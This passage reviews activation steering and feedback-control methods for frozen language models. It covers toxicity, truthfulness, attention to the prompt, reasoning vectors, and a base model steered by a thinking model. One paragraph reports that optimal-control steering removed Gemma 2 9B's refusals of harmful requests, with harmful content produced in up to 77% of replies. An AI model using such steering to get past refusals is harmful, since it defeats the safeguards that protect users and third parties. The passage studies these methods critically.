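Skifstad and colleagues tested the method on toxicity, truthfulness, refusal and inserting arbitrary concepts into stories. They also built a PID controller that uses live readings and the same targets, so stored and live errors can be roughly compared. In the table, toxicity is the share of toxic continuations, and truthfulness is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. All figures are percentages.

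| Test and model | Unsteered | PID Steering (stored) | PID (live) | Optimal control (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Toxicity, Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma 2 2B | 48.64 | 58.07 | 58.26 | 67.81 |
| Truthfulness, Llama 3 8B | 46.22 | 58.07 | 62.99 | 63.63 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-14B | 53.17 | 53.30 | 61.48 | 76.28 |

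Live readings made the biggest difference in Qwen2.5-14B, where the stored vectors hardly worked. In the two smaller models, the stored and live PID controllers reduced toxicity about equally. PID Steering's truthfulness results for Gemma and Llama are identical, including the error margins, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The researchers tuned every method's settings to do well on the scores they report, which favours methods with more settings to tune.

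The truthfulness test is the most relevant to recall because its questions invite popular misconceptions, which a model has read many times. But the correct answers are mostly stored facts too, so a model can score higher without inferring anything. Steering for truthfulness also lowered Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU score from 78.8% to 71.7%, while Llama's stayed about the same.

Any loop of this type could stop a model from answering 36 without getting it to answer 39. The jailbreaking results show a similar failure. Unsteered, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B refused all 104 harmful requests in the test. With optimal control at the final token, it refused none, but it gave the harmful content only 14% of the time. Most replies neither refused nor addressed the request. Steering every token raised the rate of harmful content to 77%.

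### Attention to the prompt

A feedback loop can also regulate which parts of its input the model attends to. *COMPASS* (Pandya, Nagale and colleagues, 2025) targets contextual hallucinations, which are statements that the text in the prompt does not support, in open models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

For each attention head, the sensor measures the share p of the newest token's attention that goes to the supplied text and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), so a share of 20% becomes −1.39. It then computes the average, spread and change of this value over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens, which gives nine numbers per head and 9,216 for Llama 2 7B. A classifier uses these numbers to estimate the risk that the model is hallucinating. Its training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 passages. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.95, depending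 on the model and dataset.

The error is the smoothed risk minus a threshold, so a smoothed risk of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5 give an error of 0.2. The gains are 0.8 for the proportional term, 0.2 for the integral term and 0 for the derivative term, so the "PID" loop uses only two terms, like that of Eshraghi and colleagues. A derivative term reacts to the difference between neighbouring readings, and readings from single tokens tend to be noisy.

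At the next token, the controller adds a bias to the attention scores of the supplied text, in up to 16 heads per layer in the upper half of the model. Attention passes its scores through an exponential, so a bias of 0.5 multiplies the weight on the supplied text by about 1.65 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A head with 20% of its attention on that text would then have about 29% on it.

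Pandya and colleagues report that hallucination rates fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The smallest drop was for Qwen2.5-7B on one-sentence news summaries, and one of the two largest was for Llama 2 13B on questions about supplied documents. They do not give the rates before steering, so the relative improvement is unknown. They list a control that boosts random heads and a variant without the PID rule but give no scores for either, so a constant boost to the same heads might have done as well.

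The published rule may also act too slowly for short answers. To avoid sudden jumps, it lets the push grow by at most a factor of about 1.22 per token, starting from a small constant. If that constant is one millionth, the value the paper uses in another formula, a push that starts at zero needs about 66 tokens to reach 0.5, and many answers are shorter than that.

COMPASS steers a model between using its stored knowledge and using the prompt. More copying could explain its results, since the share of generated text that matches the supplied documents rose in every test.

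### Vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

Thinking models write recognizable kinds of sentences, such as "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?", and a controller might push for one kind at a time. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the activation directions behind these kinds of sentences in distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1.

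GPT-4o labelled the sentences in the models' reasoning on 500 tasks with categories such as backtracking (dropping an approach for another), expressing uncertainty, testing an example and adding outside knowledge. For each category, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled sentences and subtracted the overall average to get a vector. They included the token just before each sentence, where the model is about to begin the behaviour. To choose a layer, they estimated how much each candidate vector would change the model's next-token probabilities. The middle layers had the largest estimated effect.

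On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking or uncertainty made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common. The experiment measured the share of text showing the behaviour, so it shows that the vectors control style and strategy, but not that they improve the answers.

The same paper compared five R1 distills with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distills averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models. A smaller share of the distills' sentences added outside knowledge. This fits the idea that thinking moves a model from recall toward inference, though the longer answers may have contained as much recalled knowledge in total.

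### A thinking model inside the loop

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used such vectors to steer a base model, the version of a model before it is trained to think. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they proposed that the base model can already do each reasoning step, and that the extra training mostly teaches when to do which. To test this, they let a base model write while a thinking model decided how to steer it.

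They first sorted the thinking model's sentences by type. The model wrote about 430,000 sentences of reasoning on 12,102 MMLU-Pro questions. A sparse autoencoder with 5 to 50 features, instead of the usual thousands, grouped the sentences by their average activations, and OpenAI's o4-mini named the groups. They chose between 5 and 25 groups depending on the model, with 15 for two of the five models. The names included "Planning Next Steps", "Verifying Intermediate Steps" and "Retrieving Factual Knowledge".

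They then fitted a steering vector for each group by gradient descent. They took sentences typical of the group that the base model was unlikely to write, and adjusted the vector to make the base model more likely to write them. They also fitted one general vector, the bias vector, to randomly chosen reasoning from the thinking model. The base model's weights stayed fixed.

The loop then works as follows:

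1. The thinking model processes the text that the base model has written so far, and the autoencoder picks the group that is most active.
2. The program adds that group's vector to the base model's activations at several strengths, which produces several candidates for the next token.
3. The thinking model rates the candidates, and the program keeps the one that the thinking model finds most probable.
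4. The program appends that token to the text and starts again.

In control-loop terms, a second language model is the sensor and most of the controller, and the vectors are the actuator. Steering affected 6.5% to 21.5% of the tokens per problem, depending on the models and benchmark.

Venhoff and colleagues tested five pairs of models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each base model received the same step-by-step prompt with and without steering. The table gives percent accuracy for the base model, the steered base model and the thinking model.

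| Base model | Thinking model | GSM8K: base → steered (thinking) | MATH500: base → steered (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distill, 1.5B | 83.8 → 80.8 (80.8) | 66.2 → 68.4 (78.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distill, 8B | 37.8 → 63.4 (83.4) | 27.8 → 29.6 (79.8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distill, 14B | 90.8 → 93.0 (94.2) | 58.6 → 75.4 (86.4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distill, 32B | 92.6 → 94.4 (94.8) | 59.4 → 74.6 (86.0) |
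| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 92.6 → 94.8 (96.4) | 63.4 → 84.4 (86.4) |

The best case is Qwen2.5-32B steered by QwQ-32B, a thinking model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It gained 21 points on MATH500, closing 91% of its 23-point gap with QwQ. The worst case is Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 1.8 points of a 52-point gap.

The 91% figure is less exact than it sounds. The paper reports two MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-32B without steering, 59.4% and 63.4%, and does not explain the difference of 20 problems. On GSM8K the gaps are so small that recovering 81.8% of one means a gain of 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

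### Dividing the credit

For the best pair, Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested what remained on MATH500.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model without steering | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector and random vectors | 77.2% |
| General vector and fitted vectors, group picked at random | 77.8% |
| Full method | 84.4% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 86.4% |

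The general vector accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points and is the same for every problem, so nearly two thirds of the gain came from open-loop steering. In o4-mini's comparison of 500 pairs of answers, the base model wrote terse numbered steps, while with the general vector it restated the problem, explained its approach, recalled relevant theorems and checked intermediate results. Venhoff and colleagues describe these changes as mostly style and structure. They may matter because a base model can lose points by skipping steps that it is able to do.

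Adding vectors at random, or adding the fitted vectors regardless of the text, raised accuracy by at most one more point. Adding the right vector at the right moment raised it by a further 7.6 points, or 38 of the 500 problems. That is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be chance. This is the best evidence in the literature on frozen language models that feedback during generation improves accuracy on reasoning problems beyond what a fixed push achieves.

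The random control is weaker than it should be. The random vectors had length one, and the paper does not say that the fitted vectors did. Activations in large models are usually much longer than that, so the random vectors may have changed almost nothing.

None of the three comparisons isolates the effect of the thinking model's choice among the candidate tokens. Suppose the base model is about to write the number of pencils, and the vector makes it write 12 at one strength and 13 at another. If the thinking model gives 13 the higher probability, 13 goes into the text because of the thinking model. The loop steers the base model without changing its weights, but it depends on a second model that has had the training the base model lacks.

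In reply to a similar objection, Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to supply the right tokens for hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the choices among them also carry information. In the best case, the loop steered about 98 tokens per problem and chose among 10 vectors and 6 strengths for each one. Each choice among these 60 options can carry almost 6 bits, so the choices could carry up to about 580 bits per problem. A whole number up to a million takes only 20 bits. This doesn't show that the thinking model passed on any answers, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule out that possibility.

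The results for the smaller models suggest the same thing but are not conclusive. The researchers tried six strengths for the 32-billion-weight model but 50 combinations of strength and number of steered tokens for the smaller ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8% on MATH500 without steering, 22.4% with the narrower set and 29.6% with the wider one. Having more candidates gives the thinking model more influence, but the wider set also includes weaker steering, which the small models seem to need, since 0.1 was the strength chosen most often for Llama. On GSM8K, the smallest thinking model did worse than its base model, and steering lowered the base model's score to exactly that of the thinking model.

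Two experiments would separate these explanations. In the first, the thinking model would pick the group, but the strength would be fixed in advance, so there would be only one candidate. If accuracy stayed near 84%, the vectors and their timing would explain the result. In the second, the thinking model would choose among ordinary samples from the unsteered base model. If that alone reached 84%, the vectors would be unnecessary.

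Even a clean result would not show whether the model had moved from recall to inference. In the best case, the vector that the loop used most on MATH500 was "Stating Known Equations", which is a form of recall. It was applied to 24.3% of steered tokens, ahead of "Presenting Conclusions" and "Numeric computations". The loop seems to have helped by producing the mixture of recalled formulas, calculations and plans that competition problems need. Both benchmarks use public problems with their original numbers, and the researchers did not measure how often the model gave the original answer to an altered problem.

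The loop makes little sense as a practical tool, because anyone who can run QwQ-32B at every token could ask it for the answer directly and get 86.4%. It is useful as an experiment on what thinking models learn. A practical controller would have to replace QwQ-32B with something much smaller, such as a probe on the base model's activations. Venhoff and colleagues did not test such a controller.

### Later versions and a conflicting result

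The paper's later version, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers nine pairs of models instead of five. Four of the thinking models learned by reinforcement learning, four by imitating another model's reasoning, and one by both. The new version divides what a thinking model has learned into mechanisms, the vectors that can trigger a behaviour, and heuristics, a classifier that determines when each vector should act. These correspond to the actuator and the controller in a control loop.

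*Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’* (Nasvytis, 2025) is an independent study of the 2025 preprint, so it does not cover the later extension to nine pairs. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the preprint's idea as one of the main accounts of what training adds. It also cites evidence that thinking models do not compute more deeply at each token than their base models, and that their advantage comes from writing longer text. If so, the extra training changes the text a model writes and then builds on, and a loop that steers this text targets the right part of the process.

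One earlier experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim that base models already know how to reason. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, steering with a vector already present in the base model made the thinking version backtrack, but did not make the base model backtrack.

The backtracking vector came from the base model's own activations, but the hybrid's vectors came from gradient descent on a thinking model's sentences. This training can add information that the base model never had. The fitted vectors' success therefore shows that a small addition is enough to make a base model write such sentences, but it is weaker evidence that the base model already had the ability.

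## What control without weight changes cannot do

Some limits of steering are inherent to using a vector, and better engineering won't remove them. Others come from current methods, which vary in effect from input to input and often do worse than a written instruction.

### One push for every input

Adding αv moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. The effect on the answer can still differ between questions, because later layers respond differently to different activations.

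A gate or a feedback controller only selects which push to apply and when, so it cannot help if no available push makes the frozen layers produce 39.

An experimenter can get around this by putting the answer into the vector. A vector at the last layer that raises the score of "39" makes the model answer 39 to the pencil problem and to almost everything else. Adding a gate that applies the vector only to that problem makes the answer right, but the gate and vector together are a lookup table with one entry, and they fail when the boxes hold 14 pencils. To supply multiplication, the vector would have to change with the numbers in the problem, but it is constant.

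### How far a trained vector gets

Training the vector gives an idea of what a constant push can achieve. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights and trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training reinforced those with the right final answer in a box. The table compares the models' accuracy, in percent, when only these vectors were trained and when every weight was trained in the same way. Each model was trained and tested on the same benchmark.

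| Model | GSM8K: before | Vectors | All weights | MATH: before | Vectors | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors came within seven points of full training in every case and beat it in one. But the low starting scores make the gains look larger than they are. Llama 3.1 8B scores 1.1% on GSM8K here, but it scored 37.8% with a step-by-step prompt in Venhoff and colleagues' tests. A model that solves a problem but doesn't box its answer gets no credit, so some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format.

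Where the vectors fell short, the researchers also tried LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices whose output depends on the activation. LoRA closed most of the gap, reaching 85.4% on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 74.2% with Llama 3.1 8B. Changes that depend on the input can evidently do things that adding a constant vector cannot.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies skills a model already has. They reach this conclusion by assuming that a vector can only strengthen existing features, so the results cannot test that assumption.

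A follow-up, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used harder maths problems and averaged the accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained, random sampling | Untrained, likeliest token | Vectors, random sampling | All weights, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 24.8% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11.7% | 21.5% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

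The vectors again nearly matched full training. For Llama, though, always picking the most likely token, which only changes the decoding rule, also gives almost ten of the 14 points gained over random sampling.

With random sampling, no vector at a single layer matched the full set, although several did when the model always picked the likeliest token. In Qwen, the best single-layer vector reached about 40% accuracy with random sampling, and one at the last layer reached 29.4%. The last-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the untrained model's answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. For Llama the word was "Step", so in these cases much of what reinforcement learning found was a good opening word.

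Trained vectors also carry over unevenly to related models. Moved to a sibling with the same dimensions, they kept between 5% and 94% of the gain in all but one case, where they lowered the score. (Reasoning directions computed from averages also rotate when a model receives further training.)

*Label-free steering* (2026) trains about 100,000 such numbers without any correct answers. The frozen model answers each test problem several times, and training rewards the most common answer. This can make a model more consistent, but if most attempts at the pencil problem give 36, training reinforces that answer.

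### Inference needs recall

A steering vector that reliably suppressed recall could still make inference worse, because solving a problem step by step uses stored knowledge, such as multiplication tables. The best measurement of this dependence comes from an experiment that changed the weights.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop a model from reciting its training text. A model's loss is its prediction error, and curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. For one memorized passage, the loss rises sharply in a few directions, but these directions differ between passages. When the loss is averaged over 20 million tokens of text, it looks almost flat in those directions but still rises steeply in directions that many inputs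 share. The researchers therefore removed the flattest directions from MLP weights in three layers of OLMo 2 7B.

The share of memorized training passages the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share for memorized historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The effect on other abilities depended on the task.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
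| Factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with much arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original, down to "20 + 80 + 160", but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The damage was specific to calculation, since accuracy on the maths part of MMLU-Pro fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while accuracy on the computer science part stayed at about 26%.

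Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized its sums or computed them with specialized weights that the edit removed. Either way, the edit that removed recitation also damaged the arithmetic that word problems need. It also affected some kinds of fact more than others. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarer kinds, fell by 78% of its original level, while accuracy on some common kinds barely changed.

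Weakening recall might do little harm on syllogisms, where the premises contain everything needed. But on the pencil problem, it could remove the 36 and leave the model unable to produce the 39.

The weight edit removes a part R from a layer's original matrix W, which changes the layer's output from Wx to Wx − Rx. Because Rx depends on the input x, the change can be large for a memorized passage and small for a logic puzzle, whereas steering subtracts the same constant vector from both. Steering is more flexible, because a controller can set α to 0 for the next question but would have to swap weights to undo the edit.

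### Prompts against vectors

The limits so far would apply to any constant push. In practice, most steering methods don't reach them, and a prompt often does better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into their answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept c, relevance to the instruction r, and fluency f, and the overall score was

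3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0, so the formula penalizes a method that ruins the answer to force the concept in.

Prompting steered best, with an average score of 0.894. LoReFT, which learns to edit activations within a small set of directions, scored 0.741, and LoRA scored 0.615. The best steering vector, the trained vector ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. The difference of averages, the method used to find the reasoning direction, scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. At detecting a concept in a text, however, the difference of averages was slightly better than prompting, with an AUROC of 0.942 compared with 0.929. In a control loop, such vectors may be more useful for detecting concepts than for steering the model.

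Newer methods have overtaken prompting on this benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte's add-on, which sets a strength for each token, beat prompting on both models. The gain came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoder features can also beat simple baselines. It picks the best of 20 strengths for each feature but makes no such selection for the prompts in its comparison.

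In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what gets worse in exchange for these gains. They tested 23 methods on the same two models and added measures of knowledge, maths, bias, truthfulness and safety. The table shows some results for the 2-billion-weight model on English prompts, as changes on the 0-to-2 scales.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
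|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's add-on, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Across both models, any activation method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also had larger side effects overall. The overall side-effect score is a plain average of eleven measures, though, and some methods beat prompting on individual abilities. A user who cares about one of those abilities might prefer an activation method.

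We can learn little about recall and inference from either benchmark. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes *AxBench* for taking its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and for using prompts that weren't designed to test those concepts. An instruction to mention a bridge is also easier to write than an instruction to disregard one stored fact. When Minder and colleagues tested the choice between using and disregarding stored facts, a learned direction did better than written instructions in the original Llama.

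### Uneven effects

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and still shift the model the wrong way on many inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) added vectors for various behaviours and measured how far each one shifted the model's preference between two answers. The average effect was positive for every wording of the training prompts, but the preference shifted in the opposite direction on 29% to 43% of the test questions. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, the share was around half.

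*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same problem, looked in the training data for 36 behaviours for signs that steering would be unreliable. Each training pair gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two differences are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average, (1, 0), is close to both. If they are (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.1, 0.3), which is about 72 degrees away from each. Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions and when the vector separated examples of the behaviour from examples of its opposite. An experimenter can check both before steering. The thesis concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

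The same strength α can also affect activations differently, because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Suppose v is (4, 0). Adding it to (3, 4) gives (7, 4), which turns the activation from 53 to 30 degrees from v and lengthens it from 5 to about 8.1. Adding v to (6, 8), which points the same way as (3, 4) but is twice as long, gives (10, 8), which is 39 degrees from v. The shorter activation therefore turns by 23 degrees and the longer one by only 14.

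*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) proposes separate settings for the two effects. If u is the length-one vector at right angles to v̂ in the plane of the activation and v, the steered activation can be written as

h' = β‖h‖ (γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here ‖h‖ is the original length, γ is the cosine of the angle with v, and β scales the length. In tests on models with 1 to 70 billion weights, the angle contained nearly all the information about a concept. Probes worked as well on activations rescaled to length one as on the originals, but did little better than chance on length alone.

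Length still mattered for the quality of the text. With γ = 0.7, a strong push, lengthening activations by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in every test, whereas keeping the original length did more damage. Separate settings would make it easier to apply the same strength to different tokens and models, but they do not choose the right direction. They would not correct inputs that move the wrong way. (Syllogism vectors that lowered Gemma's score on another deduction task had a similar problem with fit.)

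### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Larger models sometimes return to the question while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated feature. When steered toward a "body positions" feature, Llama 3.3 70B began with standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

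The 70B model restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, improved on theirs in under 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count covers only restarts the model put into words. Because the test included only one large model, the researchers can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

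Much of the recovery seems to be a response to the off-topic words already in the answer. When the researchers gave the off-topic opening to the same model without steering, it restarted more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and those restarts almost always succeeded. So the model can restart without an internal detector of steering.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards. The researchers let the steered model continue from different openings and scored the continuations. The average score was 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction, so on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. Switching off 26 internal features linked to self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, while switching off random features did not reduce them.

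A rate of 3.8% is not a major obstacle to steering, and McKenzie and colleagues tested only irrelevant pushes, not pushes toward inference. But it does limit how well a controller's sensor can track the text, because a projection onto the steering direction may stay at its setpoint after the text has returned to the original topic. McKenzie and colleagues also cite work on Llama 2 in which steering was less effective in larger models. Most of the evidence for steering toward inference comes from models with far fewer than 70 billion weights.

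### Steering as a change of prior

The tug between text and vector fits a theory that treats both as ways of changing a probability. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use Bayes' rule, which updates the odds of a hypothesis from its prior odds (before the evidence) as evidence arrives. The hypothesis here is that a certain concept, such as a persona, should govern the answer. Examples in the prompt are evidence for it, and steering changes the prior. In logarithms the contributions add:

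log odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

In this formula, b is the prior, or the model's starting tendency, a is the model's sensitivity to the vector, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ is the weight of the evidence. Because the exponent k is below 1, each further example adds less evidence than the one before. The probability of the behaviour is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), which is an S-shaped function of the log odds.

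Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and k = ½. Without steering, the odds start at about 1 to 400 and become even after 36 examples, because √36 = 6. With α = 1 they become even after 16 examples, and with α = 2 after 4.

The theory predicts that the behaviour follows an S-curve as examples accumulate and another as the steering strength α grows. It also predicts that the two effects add, so the tipping point, the number of examples at which the model switches behaviour, can be computed from α. Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions already answered in character. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, and 0.97 with the tipping points. A task with swapped sentiment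 labels gave similar results.

The S-curve helps explain why one value of α works on some inputs and seems to do nothing on others. A push that adds 4 to the log odds raises the probability from 12% to 88% if the log odds start at −2, but only from 0.03% to 1.8% if they start at −8. The curve can't explain why some inputs shift the wrong way, since the formula gives every input the same shift.

The fitted curve describes average behaviour, not single answers, and holds only within a range of steering strengths. Steering worked at one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. The formula also assumes that concepts don't interfere with each other, but *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering toward sadness also changed a model's estimate of anger.

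In the pencil problem, the competing hypotheses might be "this is the familiar problem" and "this is a new one". A sentence in the prompt that points out the 13 is evidence about this problem only, whereas a steering vector shifts the odds equally for every problem, including those where the familiar answer is correct. Even a model that is certain the problem is new still has to multiply correctly. Bigelow and colleagues did not test recall against inference, so this is an extrapolation from their results on personas.

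### Behind a commercial interface

Most users reach the strongest models through a company's interface, which accepts text and a few settings but does not expose activations. They cannot use steering vectors, probes or gates on activations unless the company provides them. Some companies provide such tools for open models. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, found their 26 features through Ember, a hosted service from Goodfire that reads the internal features of Llama 3.3 70B.

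Text can replace some of what steering vectors do. If an interface lets the user write the first words of the answer, an opening such as "To" or "Step" may give part of the gain of a trained vector. Such openings helped base or older models, though, and a current thinking model may have nothing left to gain. An added instruction can also encourage self-correction. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of steered answers. On the Bayesian account, examples in the prompt can substitute for a steering vector, but they have to suit the task. Worked syllogisms lowered accuracy in most of the models that Valentino and colleagues tested.

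A user can also use the written answers as a sensor. For example, a program can send the pencil problem three times, with 13, 14 and 15 pencils in each box. Answers of 39, 42 and 45 match the changed numbers, while 36 each time suggests recall. If the answer stays at 36, the program can turn on thinking or ask the model to restate the numbers first, and then check again. This is a closed loop that doesn't require access to the model's activations. It takes several calls per question, and it works only for problems where the program has been told which detail to change and how the answer should change.
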